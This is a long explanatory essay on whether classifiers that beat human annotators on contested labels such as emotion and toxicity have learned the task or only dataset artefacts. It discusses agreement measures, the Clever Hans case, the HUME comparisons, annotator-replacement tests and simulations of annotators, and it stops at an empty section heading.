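# When a classifier outscores its human annotators on a contested label: has it learned the task or the dataset's artefacts?

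## Contested labels, human agreement and shortcuts

One post in a dataset for testing emotion classifiers begins "I feel like such a noob when the customers make really dull" and goes on to complain about jokes the writer is supposed to find funny. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of people and text models on 16 datasets, points out that a reader could reasonably label the post as sadness, anger or even surprise. The dataset stores only one answer. If that answer is "anger" and a model also answers "anger", the model is marked correct, but we can't tell from the score whether it identified the writer's mood, identified the impression the words make on most readers, or only matched a decision somebody made while putting the dataset together.

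Labels such as "sad", "toxic" and "deceptive" are contested, meaning that informed people often disagree about which items deserve them. On some datasets with contested labels, a trained model now matches the stored answers more often than annotators (the people who assign the labels) do. On the dataset with the post about the customers, people matched 45.8% of the answers and the best model matched 75.4%. Such a model could have learned to recognise the quality being labelled and to ignore the slips that individual people make. The same score could also come from learning topics, set phrases or labelling habits that predict the answers only in that dataset.

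A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an item. Its developers train it on thousands of labelled items, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. They then score it on labelled items that they kept out of the training. A modern classifier usually starts with a good deal of general knowledge about language, but for the task itself, developers use the stored labels both to train it and to score it. Any regularity that connects text to label will raise the score, whether or not a person would regard it as a reason for the label.

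### Where official labels come from

The official label is the answer that counts as correct in a dataset. Researchers often call it the gold label, which makes it sound more reliable than it is. There are four common ways of making one.

The most familiar way to settle a contested label is a vote. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected 58,000 Reddit comments and had people mark each one for 27 emotions or as neutral. Three people read each comment, and two more read it if the first three had no label in common. At least two people agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. So for about 63% of the comments, exactly two people chose the most popular label.

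In other projects, an adjudicator reviews the annotators' work and decides the final label. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) reports that Clinical TempEval, a 2015 competition to build systems that find events and times in medical notes, worked this way, so each official label was one trained person's judgement.

A rule can also assign labels without an annotator. The post about the customers comes from a dataset described in *CARER* (Saravia, Liu and colleagues, 2018). *CARER* assigns each of 339 hashtags to an emotion and treats the emotion of the hashtag at the end of a tweet as the correct label. A tweet ending in #mad counts as anger, one ending in #grief as sadness, and one ending in #strange as surprise. The post's official label therefore depends on which hashtag its writer happened to type last, and an annotator who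 sees only the remaining text has to guess it.

Finally, the label may come from the item's source. When El Assadi and colleagues asked people to sort scientific papers by subject, the official grouping came from the categories on the preprint server arXiv. Deception research often uses this method, since a researcher who pays people to write false statements knows which are false.

### The official label and the true label

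The true label is the correct answer under the task's definition. It may differ from the official label, and often nobody can observe it. If 20 of 100 comments have the wrong official label, a model that always gives the true label scores 80%, while one that reproduces every official label scores 100%.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow an idea from survey research, where statisticians have long distinguished what a respondent reports from what is true. In their model, an annotator's label reflects the true label plus three kinds of error: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable habits, and momentary slips. An ambiguous claim about coffee and depression may mislead everybody who reads it, while a question about vitamin D may mislead only people without medical knowledge. Somebody who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth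 is may still press the wrong button when tired.

All of that assumes each item has one true label. For offensiveness or toxicity, Chew and colleagues allow each annotator their own true label, which combines a shared reading of the item with that person's stable departure from it. Two people can disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive and each give the same answer again next week, without either making an error by their own standard.

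The same labelling errors can seem to come from hard items or from differences in how consistent the annotators are, depending on how a correct label is defined. Chew and colleagues compared two definitions on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, and two months later they reviewed the labels, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When errors were measured against the consensus, they varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the statistical model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they were measured against what each annotator still accepted on review, the variation between items almost vanished (0.05) and the variation between annotators grew to 1.19. Four annotators are very few for estimating how much annotators differ, so the reversal deserves more weight than the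 size of the 1.19 figure.

Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, objects to the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the different views cannot all hold, and prefers "variation". A vote on whether a remark is hateful gives one answer even when two groups of readers have good reasons for different ones. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model trained on the results may reproduce the majority's perspective.

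Contested labels differ in whether they have a true answer. Whether a person was lying nearly always has one, though observers have poor access to it, while whether a joke is toxic may have no single answer. Emotion falls in between, and much depends on the wording of the task. "What did the writer feel?" has an answer that the writer may know, but the answer to "What does the text express?" varies among readers. Anyone who claims that a model detects emotion better than people needs to specify which question they mean.

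### How often people agree

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators give the same item the same label. The simplest version, raw agreement, is the share of items on which they match. Its weakness is that two people who label at random will also match some of the time, and will match very often if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

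κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed agreement and E is the agreement to expect by chance if each annotator kept to their own overall rate for each label but applied the labels without looking. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here are two invented annotators, A and B, labelling 100 comments:

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 10 | 10 | 20 |
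| A: not toxic | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 comments, so O is 0.80. Each marks 20% of the comments as toxic, so by chance both would say "toxic" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the comments and "not toxic" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes E 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If both annotators had marked half the comments as toxic and still agreed on 80, E would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. The same raw agreement can therefore give quite different kappas, so it makes little sense to compare kappas across datasets without looking at how common each label is.

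Agreement on contested labels tends to be modest. El Assadi and colleagues found values of 0.39 for emotion and 0.55 for toxicity, using a measure related to Cohen's kappa that also works for more than two annotators. Boguslav and Cohen cite a study of deception in material from real trials, where kappas were between 0.01 and 0.20, hardly better than chance. Careless work, vague instructions, hard items and honest differences of reading all lower kappa, so a low value doesn't show which of them caused it. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct, since annotators may share a bias that leads them to make the same errors.

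A model can score above the agreement between its human annotators. Agreement compares one annotator with another, while a model's score compares its output with the official label, and that output can be closer to the official label than two annotators' answers are to each other. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored above the agreement between annotators. Many researchers have assumed that agreement limits how well a machine can score. Boguslav and Cohen quote another six papers that state this outright, and could find no original source for it.

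### Cues, artefacts and shortcuts

A cue is any feature of an item that helps predict its label. The word "furious" is a cue for anger, but the word "customers", the length of a post or a missing full stop might be one too.

An artefact is a link between a cue and the official label that comes from how the dataset was made. Suppose a team takes its toxic comments from a football forum and its harmless ones from a gardening forum. The word "referee" will then predict toxicity in the dataset, but not when the model is used on comments from football fans in general.

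A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on although it is not part of the task. Some shortcuts exploit artefacts, which are properties of the dataset, but a model may never use a given artefact, and a shortcut may rest on a correlation that also holds outside the dataset. Swearing, for example, probably goes with hostility in most places where people write, but a model that marks every swear word as toxic has not learned to tell an insult from an exclamation. Calling a cue a shortcut requires first deciding what belongs to the task, and people may disagree about that when the label is contested.

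Shortcuts also give a model an advantage over annotators. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, note that a system can exploit accidental correlations between training and test items and so give the correct answer without clear evidence for it. An annotator with a page of instructions cannot discover, for example, that comments containing "referee" tend to be labelled "toxic" in a set of 9,000 they have never seen.

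The classic case of a shortcut is Hans, a horse owned by the Berlin schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping his hoof, and in 1904 an official commission found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (1907), Oskar Pfungst describes later tests in which he showed the horse cards with numbers on them and varied whether the questioner knew the number. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did.

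Somebody was therefore giving Hans the answer, and Pfungst went on to find out how. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking a question, which made Hans start tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the right number, which made him stop. As a last check, Pfungst produced the cue on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20.

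A test that only partly removes a cue can make a shortcut look like ability. An earlier attempt to test Hans nearly gave the wrong result for this reason. Von Osten had first supplied blinders that were too small, so in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39 trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, so the horse appeared to answer correctly more than half the time without visual help.

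Pfungst's experiment was easier to interpret than a test on contested labels because everyone agreed on what number was on the card. The horse's performance also disappeared almost entirely once he removed the cue, whereas classifiers seldom fail so completely.

### Three explanations of a score above the annotators

A model may outscore its annotators because it does the task better. People misread, get tired and use different thresholds for the same label. A model trained on many people's labels can approximate the judgement they would converge on, and it applies that judgement consistently.

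Or it may be using shortcuts, in which case the extra points come from cues like "referee" and belong to the dataset.

The model may also have learned a labelling convention, a rule that the official labels follow but that is not evident from the label's name. For example, under the rule used by Saravia and colleagues, a tweet saying that the writer feels strange today is labelled "surprise" if it ends with the hashtag #strange. Few annotators given only the word "surprise" would guess this, but a model can learn it from thousands of labelled tweets. Such a model has learned something real about how the official labels work, but it has not become a better judge of surprise. An annotator who had been told the rule could apply it too.

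El Assadi and colleagues lean towards this last kind of explanation for the emotion dataset, largely because agreement between people was low. They think the models probably did better by consistently reproducing arbitrary label patterns. On the toxicity dataset the best model was also well ahead, with 86.7% against 73.3% for people, but they think improvement in models there is probably genuine, since agreement was higher. Kappa is too weak a basis for this distinction. Agreement would be low if an unstated convention left annotators guessing, but also if the task were simply hard and the model better at it. Moderate agreement doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because they can raise a model's score however well people agree.

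More than one explanation can be true of the same model. It may classify angry posts more consistently than a tired annotator, have learned that "strange" goes with surprise, and use the word "customers" as a cue when the other evidence is unclear. When a model scores 20 points above its annotators, how much each explanation contributes to the score matters most if the model will be used on data from outside its dataset. Skill at the task should largely carry over to the new data. A learned convention helps only where the labels follow the same rule, and a shortcut fails wherever the accidental link is absent. The separate contributions may not add up to the total, because a model can have two cues that are each sufficient for the same correct answer, and removing one of them then leaves the score unchanged.

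## Checking that the model really scores above the annotators

A model can appear several points ahead of its annotators without being any better than them if the two were scored against different sets of answers, on different items, or with different measures. So it makes sense to check that the lead is real before asking whether the model learned the task or a shortcut.

The 20 systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected show why a system's score and its annotators' agreement should be on the same measure before they are compared. Boguslav and Cohen found about 100 papers that mentioned both figures, and six of them contained systems that scored above the agreement. The median score of the 20 systems was 0.836, while the median agreement between annotators was 0.75. Nearly all the scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share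 of the positive items that it finds. Boguslav and Cohen defend comparing F1 with kappa, arguing that the two are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero. That is roughly true when people mark where a phrase begins and ends, but not when they choose between two labels. One of the six papers is about deception, with kappas of at most 0.20. If half the statements are deceptive and annotators use both labels equally often, a kappa of 0.20 means that two people agree on 60% of them. A system with an F1 score of 0.60 would then seem to be 40 points ahead of the annotators.

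Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the leads are more than noise, because agreement and system score have a correlation of 0.81 across the 20 systems. But easy tasks raise both figures, so the correlation could appear even if every lead were luck. The medical competition Clinical TempEval gives better evidence. Many of its systems matched or beat the agreement between two annotators, but only a few beat the agreement between an annotator and the adjudicator who set the official labels. The second comparison is fairer because it measures people and systems against the same person's decisions.

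### People and models on the same items

El Assadi and colleagues gave people and 13 embedding models the same items and scored both against the official labels. Embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each English task had two annotators, and every task had 20 to 50 items. The annotators co-authored the study and were all men aged 20 to 35 who had worked in language technology.

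Over all the tasks, people averaged 77.6 and the best model 80.1, and only three of the 13 models finished ahead of the people. The gaps were much larger on these three:

| Dataset | Items | People | Best model | Agreement between the two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 48 | 45.8% | 75.4% | kappa 0.39 |
| Toxicity | 45 | 73.3% | 86.7% | kappa 0.55 |
| arXiv papers | 30 | 49.2 | 84.6 | −0.001 |

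The arXiv task was to sort papers into groups, and its scores measure how well a grouping matches the official one on a scale from 0 to 100. The agreement figure comes from a measure on which 0 is chance level, so the two annotators' groupings matched no better than chance. The human score of 49.2 is the average of their very different scores, 35.3 and 63.2, and a third annotator could have changed it substantially.

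In their full results, El Assadi and colleagues list the best model's score on emotion as 75.4%, about 30 points ahead of people. Their discussion instead gives 87.1%, which would make the lead 41 points, but that figure is the model's average over the four English classification datasets (75.4, 86.7, 90.9 and 95.5).

That is still a big lead, but very few models have it. Seven of the 13 scored below the people on emotion, and four of the other six were less than 11 points ahead. Only two models, Jasper and Stella, scored above 70%, and the same team describes both in one paper.

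### One annotator, three scores

The human score also depends on whose answers count as correct. Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, mark comments as toxic or not toxic. Each comment has a true label, each annotator gives it 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

A scores 0.80 against the true labels. If B's answers are the reference, A scores 0.68, because the two agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the reference is the majority vote of all three, A scores 0.84, because A disagrees with the majority only when B and C both give the other answer. This happens 16% of the time, when either A is right and they are both wrong (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032) or A is wrong and they are both right (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128).

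A has exactly the same skill in all three cases. A's own vote helps to decide the majority, which is why the second score is higher than A's real accuracy. A model has no vote, so it gets no such help. The table adds two models whose errors are independent of the annotators':

| Reference | Annotator, 80% right | Model, 80% right | Model, 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colleague | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
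| Majority of A, B and C | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| True label | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Many reports compare the agreement between two annotators with a model's score against the majority vote. Here those figures are 0.68 and 0.70, so the weaker model appears to beat annotators who are better at the task. The opposite mistake is to score annotator A against a majority that includes A's own vote, which makes an equally skilled model look 10 points worse than A.

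Both problems go away if the annotator and the model are scored against the same reference labels and neither helped make them. With only three annotators, the two who remain after one is left out will sometimes disagree and give no majority, so it helps to have more than three.

El Assadi and colleagues used new annotators, whose votes could not have influenced the official labels, but how they combined two people's answers into one human score is less clear. On a dataset of tweets labelled by sentiment, they report a human score of 84.4% but say the two annotators agreed on only 62.2% of the items. These figures are inconsistent if 84.4% is the average of the two annotators' scores. Two people who are wrong on an average of 15.6% of items can disagree on at most 31.2%, so they would have to agree on at least 68.8%. Either the human score was calculated another way, such as from one person's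 answers, or one of the figures is wrong.

### Items, pay and instructions

In 2023 Tedeschi and colleagues examined claims that models had become superhuman at understanding language. Newer models have long overtaken the systems they discuss, but their criticisms concern how the tests were run, and the same faults can occur with any model. Their main case was SuperGLUE, where the best systems outscored people on six of the ten language tasks.

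On seven of the ten tasks, people and systems did not answer the same set of items. On one task of yes-or-no questions, the systems answered 3,245 and the people answered 100. A random sample of 100 favours neither side, but it makes the human score much less certain, and an unusually hard sample can lower that score by several points.

The human scores were also calculated in different ways. Most tasks used the majority vote of several workers, one averaged four people's separate scores, and an early version of the reading test SQuAD compared one person's answer with those of the others. As the example with A, B and C shows, these methods can give quite different results for equally good annotators. A majority vote combines several people's answers, so a model that beats it has done more than beat a typical person.

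Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where the researchers reported it. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap on the worst-paid task. That is plausible, but nobody repeated the task at a higher wage to test this.

Some official labels were wrong. In one reading task, "Mass of the object" was marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. In another task, people had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Tedeschi and colleagues showed six of its items to 25 people at a conference, and the majority disagreed with the official label on three. The researchers had picked the six, so this is weak evidence of the error rate in the whole dataset. But on items like these, an annotator can lose points for an answer that most readers would accept.

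They also cite earlier work by Nangia and Bowman, who kept only the items on which five people all agreed. The gap between humans and systems widened by more than three points on average, and on some tasks the systems scored lower than they had on the full test. That fits the idea that the systems had learned quirks of the unclear items. However, choosing items because people agree on them itself favours people.

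Annotator instructions are a particular problem with contested labels. El Assadi and colleagues could not find detailed guidelines for many of their datasets, so they wrote their own from the descriptions in the original papers. No guidelines could have been complete for the emotion dataset, because its labels came from hashtags.

Anyone reporting that a model "beats humans" should also specify which humans. The annotators in this comparison had no special training for the tasks, and El Assadi and colleagues expect that experts would do better, especially on technical material. It is fairly clear who would be an expert on the arXiv papers. For toxicity, a moderator who knows a site's rules and a member of the group under attack both have a claim to be experts, and they may give different answers.

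### The model has seen the labels

Even when the model and the annotators are scored on the same items against the same reference, the model usually has a large advantage. To get labels from an embedding model, researchers train a small classifier on labelled examples from the dataset, whereas the annotators had only the instructions.

El Assadi and colleagues also tested nine large language models (LLMs), giving them the same instructions as the people. On emotion, the LLMs scored between 29.2% and 43.1%, all below the people's 45.8%. On toxicity, they scored between 60.0% and 75.6%, close to the people's 73.3%. Only models with a classifier trained on the official labels had the large leads on these two datasets.

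This suggests that the labelled examples helped a great deal, but it doesn't indicate what the classifier learned from them. It could have learned to distinguish anger from sadness better, or it could have learned a rule about hashtags. The LLMs also differ from the embedding models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

The result was quite different for English sentiment, where the LLMs scored between 93% and 100% and the people 77.5%, although both had the same instructions. Training on the dataset's labels is not needed to explain that lead, unless the dataset was already in the LLMs' training data. The two annotators agreed on only 62.5% of the items, so at least one of them did rather badly. A fairer test for emotion would give labelled examples to the people as well as the models.

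### What 48 items can show

The people's 45.8% on emotion corresponds to 22 correct answers out of 48. Another 48 posts would have given a somewhat different score, and a confidence interval estimates how different. El Assadi and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. With p as the observed share, n as the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

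[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.458 and n = 48, this gives 0.461 ± 0.136, or an interval of 32.6% to 59.7%. The best model's 75.4% is well above that interval. On toxicity, the interval is 59.0% to 84.0%, and the best model's 86.7% is just above it. El Assadi and colleagues count both leads as statistically significant.

That rule treats the model's score as exact, although it comes from the same few items. A better method is to compare the two sides only on the items that one got right and the other got wrong. On toxicity, the people got 33 of 45 items right and the model got 39. If the model was right wherever the people were, then it alone was right on six items and the people alone on none, a split that would happen by luck about 3% of the time. But the model alone may have been right on 12 items and the people alone on six. A split at least that uneven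 would happen by luck about 24% of the time, and we can't tell from the totals alone which case is real.

The model's lead on emotion is probably real for these annotators, while its lead on toxicity may not be. On emotion, the model had about 36 correct answers and the people had 22. Even with the least favourable overlap, the model would be right on 26 items that the people got wrong, and wrong on 12 that they got right. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time.

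Even these figures are a little generous, because the best of 13 models on a small set of posts probably had some luck. The calculation also allows for a different choice of posts but not of people, and the choice of people may matter more when there are only two.

### Testing the model as a replacement annotator

Another approach is to test, without official labels, whether the model could take an annotator's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed such a test for LLMs in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, but the calculation works for any classifier.

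At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the model labels them too. The test sets one person aside, say A, and checks whether A or the model agrees better with the others. If A calls a comment toxic while the model, B and C do not, the model wins that item. If A and the model match equally many colleagues, the item is a tie and counts for both. This produces two shares: the share of items on which the model does at least as well as A (M), and the share on which A does at least as well as the model (H). A significance test then checks whether

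M > H − ε

The margin ε allows for a model being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. They repeat the comparison, setting aside each annotator in turn, correct for the number of comparisons, and pass the model if it succeeds against at least half the annotators.

A model can pass the test and still be worse than an expert annotator. Suppose it does at least as well as the expert on 75% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 90%. The model is 15 points behind but can still pass with a margin of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues tried different margins on four LLMs, and all four failed on every dataset but one when the margin was below 0.05.

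To test whether a model outperforms people, they set the margin to zero and replace the colleagues' answers with the official labels. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam, and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60, but it beats only one of the three people.

Weak annotators can make the test too easy, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report inter-annotator agreement alongside the result. They also prove that a model that always gives the majority's answer does at least as well as every annotator on every item. The test therefore rewards agreement with the group, even when the group is wrong.

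This makes it a useful check on the emotion result. A classifier that had learned to answer "surprise" whenever a post contains "strange" would gain points against the hashtag labels but probably lose them against a panel of readers. If a model has a 30-point lead on the official labels but fails against the panel, a labelling convention and a shortcut both become likely explanations.

The test requires the same people to label every item, and crowdsourced datasets often don't meet that condition. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes it. The AltRA-Test draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It measures the agreement among the three, replaces one of them at random with the model's label, and measures the agreement again. The model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.40, for instance,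 disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so agreement with the model included has to stay above 0.34. The AltRA-Test repeats this procedure several hundred times, and the model passes if it stays within the margin in at least about 95% of the runs.

In simulations where Omar and colleagues knew the true labels, the test with 100 items passed 88% of the models that were better than the annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. But random answers sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so they advise using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. The arXiv task would not meet that threshold. The emotion and toxicity tasks probably would, but each has only two annotators, when the test needs three, and fewer than half the recommended number of items.

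Omar and colleagues then tried 18 LLMs on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. With each model's best prompt, the number rose to 95, though taking the best of several attempts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model on the panel than without it. Results varied greatly between datasets. Every text model passed on restaurant-review sentiment, and none passed on hate speech.

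One of the datasets covers the safety of chatbot conversations and records the annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on this dataset when compared with the annotators as a whole. When Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one model still passed; the other three failed among Latinx annotators. On a contested label, a model can therefore replace the average annotator well but still be a poor substitute for some annotators.

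Both tests use the annotators as the standard. If three annotators and the model all read a sarcastic "great, another Monday" as joy, the model matches the panel perfectly. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors the model shares with the annotators.

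## How a model can beat its annotators by learning the task

A model that learns only from people's labels can be right more often than those people, though many researchers have assumed otherwise. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, an early study in which seven people marked noun phrases in sentences, treats the annotators' match with the official answers as an upper bound for any system trained on their labels. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems that scored above such a bound, but *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) still estimates an upper bound for models from how well single annotators match the combined human answer, while allowing that a model may exceed the estimate.

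### Averaging out the errors

Suppose again that each annotator gives the true label 80% of the time and that their errors are independent, so that any two of them agree on 68% of items. A majority of three is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of 89.6%. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. The majority is more accurate than a single annotator because the annotators err on different items, and the others usually outvote whoever is wrong.

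A model can average in the same way even if each training item has only one label. If the training data contains 1,000 similar insults, annotators who are right 80% of the time will label about 800 of them "toxic" and 200 "not toxic". Nothing in the text distinguishes the 200 mislabelled insults from the rest, so the model matches the most labels by answering "toxic" to every comment of this kind. If it learns every kind of comment this well, it is always right, even though one in five of its training labels was wrong. It would match 80% of a single annotator's answers, while a second annotator would match only 68%.

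A model can do this with a single annotator. *Transcendence* (2024) proves it for an annotator who answers at random on some items and correctly on the rest. With two labels, a person who guesses on 40% of items is right on 80%. A model that perfectly learns how this person answers and always gives the more probable answer will beat them. If it instead sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it would make as many errors as the person.

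The gain can be very large when there are many possible wrong answers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented many facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each held false beliefs about some of them. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the experts' writing. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The experts' false beliefs were random and spread over many answers, so the true answer was usually the most common one.

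With two labels there is only one wrong answer, so annotators who get an item wrong all choose the same label. If five annotators are each right 20% of the time, taking their majority vote lowers accuracy to 5.8%.

Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it. They show that a model can still beat all its sources if people mostly write about what they know, because better-informed people then supply more of the answers on each topic. This could help a model classify posts in a dialect if speakers of that dialect did most of the labelling, but not if the researchers assigned posts at random.

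Averaging also doesn't remove errors that a person makes consistently. If an annotator always reads sarcasm as joy, a model trained on their labels will do the same. People who mark phrases by a slightly wrong rule tend to apply it every time, which may be why a system trained on one annotator's labels in the noun-phrase study scored almost exactly as well as that annotator.

### A model of one expert

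Psychologists had found by 1970 that a model could beat the person it imitates. Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients, all diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The clinicians had rated the patients from least to most psychotic using their scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 of the scores to that clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

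He then measured how strongly the ratings and the formulas correlated with the diagnoses. The formula correlated more strongly than its clinician in 25 of the 29 cases, and the average correlation was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half the patients and tested them on the other half, they did better than the clinicians in 86% of the comparisons. Even formulas fitted to a tenth of the patients did better in 72% of the comparisons on the rest.

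The improvement is small, and an equation that Goldberg took from earlier work shows where it comes from:

clinician's correlation = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's correlation = G·Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best formula of this kind predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ is how well the clinician's own formula predicts the clinician's ratings. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what the formulas leave unexplained in the diagnosis and in the ratings, so it is positive if the clinician notices something useful that a weighted sum misses.

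The average values were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C. The formula therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. For the clinician, multiplying by Rₛ lowers this to 0.24, and the insight that the formula lacks adds back only about 0.05. But in one of the seven groups of patients, C was 0.19 and the typical clinician outscored the typical formula by 0.20 to 0.13.

If formulas beat clinicians by removing inconsistency, they should have no advantage once averaging the clinicians' ratings has removed it. Goldberg found that they had none. The average rating of all 29 clinicians correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a formula fitted to that average correlated 0.33.

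But 0.35 was still well below the 0.46 of the best formula, which Goldberg fitted to the actual diagnoses. The 0.46 is slightly too high because he fitted and scored the formula on the same patients. Even so, most of the gap is probably because the clinicians as a group gave some scores too much weight and others too little. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that a model of judges with "common misconceptions" will also use a poor strategy.

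A later article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, presents evidence that formulas beat clinical intuition even when every cue has the same weight. A formula can therefore beat an expert without capturing much of the expert's judgement, as long as someone has chosen sensible cues for it. Goldberg's formulas used only the questionnaire scores, whereas a text classifier can use any word in the dataset.

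### Simulated annotators

Most datasets combine labels from several people with different habits. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated such annotators to change one habit at a time.

Each item in their simulation is a number x, drawn from a bell curve around zero. We can think of it as the hostility of a comment. An annotator marks the comment as toxic with probability

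1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which is 50% when x is 0, 73% when x is 1 and 95% when x is 3. Two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Richie and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with the same form as the annotators' rule, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

The model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 between the annotators. A comment with x = 1 shows why. Each annotator calls it toxic 73% of the time, so both call it toxic 53% of the time (0.73²) and both call it harmless 7% of the time (0.27²), which means they agree about 61% of the time. The model always calls it toxic, so it agrees with each annotator 73% of the time.

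The two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could equally be one person who labels everything twice. The rate at which people agree with themselves is therefore not an upper limit on a model's score either.

Richie and colleagues also suggest why so many researchers believed in a ceiling. Across the 100 runs, agreement between annotators correlated with the model's score at 0.48, even though the task was equally hard every time. An annotator who happens to give the more probable label more often will agree more with both the model and the other annotator. Earlier models were also poor, so they tended to score below the annotators, which made agreement look like a limit.

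Richie and colleagues then made the annotators more realistic. They tried 54 combinations of settings, with 400 runs of each.

The model's lead grew when the annotators had different thresholds. Suppose one annotator marks everything above x = 0.5 as toxic, the other marks everything above −0.5, and neither makes slips. They disagree on every comment in between, 38% of the total, and agree on the other 62%. A model trained on both sets of labels puts its threshold near zero, so it agrees with each annotator on 81% of comments.

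The model outscores the annotators by 19 points, even though they made no errors by their own standards. It has learned a compromise between two definitions of toxicity, and its labels are better than theirs only if that compromise is the right definition. On contested labels, a good part of a model's lead could come from this kind of compromise.

Some evidence suggests that real annotators differ in this way. In the HateXplain dataset, people labelled posts and highlighted the words behind their decision. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares pairs of annotators on posts near the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive". Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% highlighted substantially the same words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. The highlights of pairs who chose the same label did not overlap more. So annotators who chose different labels often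 seem to have disagreed about how bad the words were, though two people can also highlight the same slur and understand it differently. Models were not accurate on these posts, whether they were trained on majority votes, the full spread of labels or each annotator's labels separately.

The model also kept its lead when the annotators were less noisy. At the lowest noise level, an annotator calls a comment with x = 1 toxic more than 99% of the time, instead of 73%. At that level, with small differences in threshold and a slightly handicapped model, kappa between the annotators was 0.61, a respectable value for real data, and the model still outscored them.

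Missing information did hurt the model. In some runs, the annotators used an additional variable that was hidden from the model, much as a reader might know who wrote a comment while the model has only the text. The model lost in eight of the 54 combinations, all with a hidden variable. In seven of the eight, Richie and colleagues had also made the model choose its answers partly at random. When it always gave its more probable answer, it lost in only one of 27 combinations. In that combination, the hidden variable had its greatest weight, and the annotators had identical thresholds and very little noise.

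These simulations show that learning the task is enough for a model to outscore its annotators. They can't show that a real model outscored its annotators this way, because the simulated model had no shortcut to learn. Its only variable was one that the annotators used themselves. The simulations also had no true label, so the scores measure how well the model matches people, not how often it is right.

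### Bounds when nobody knows the true label

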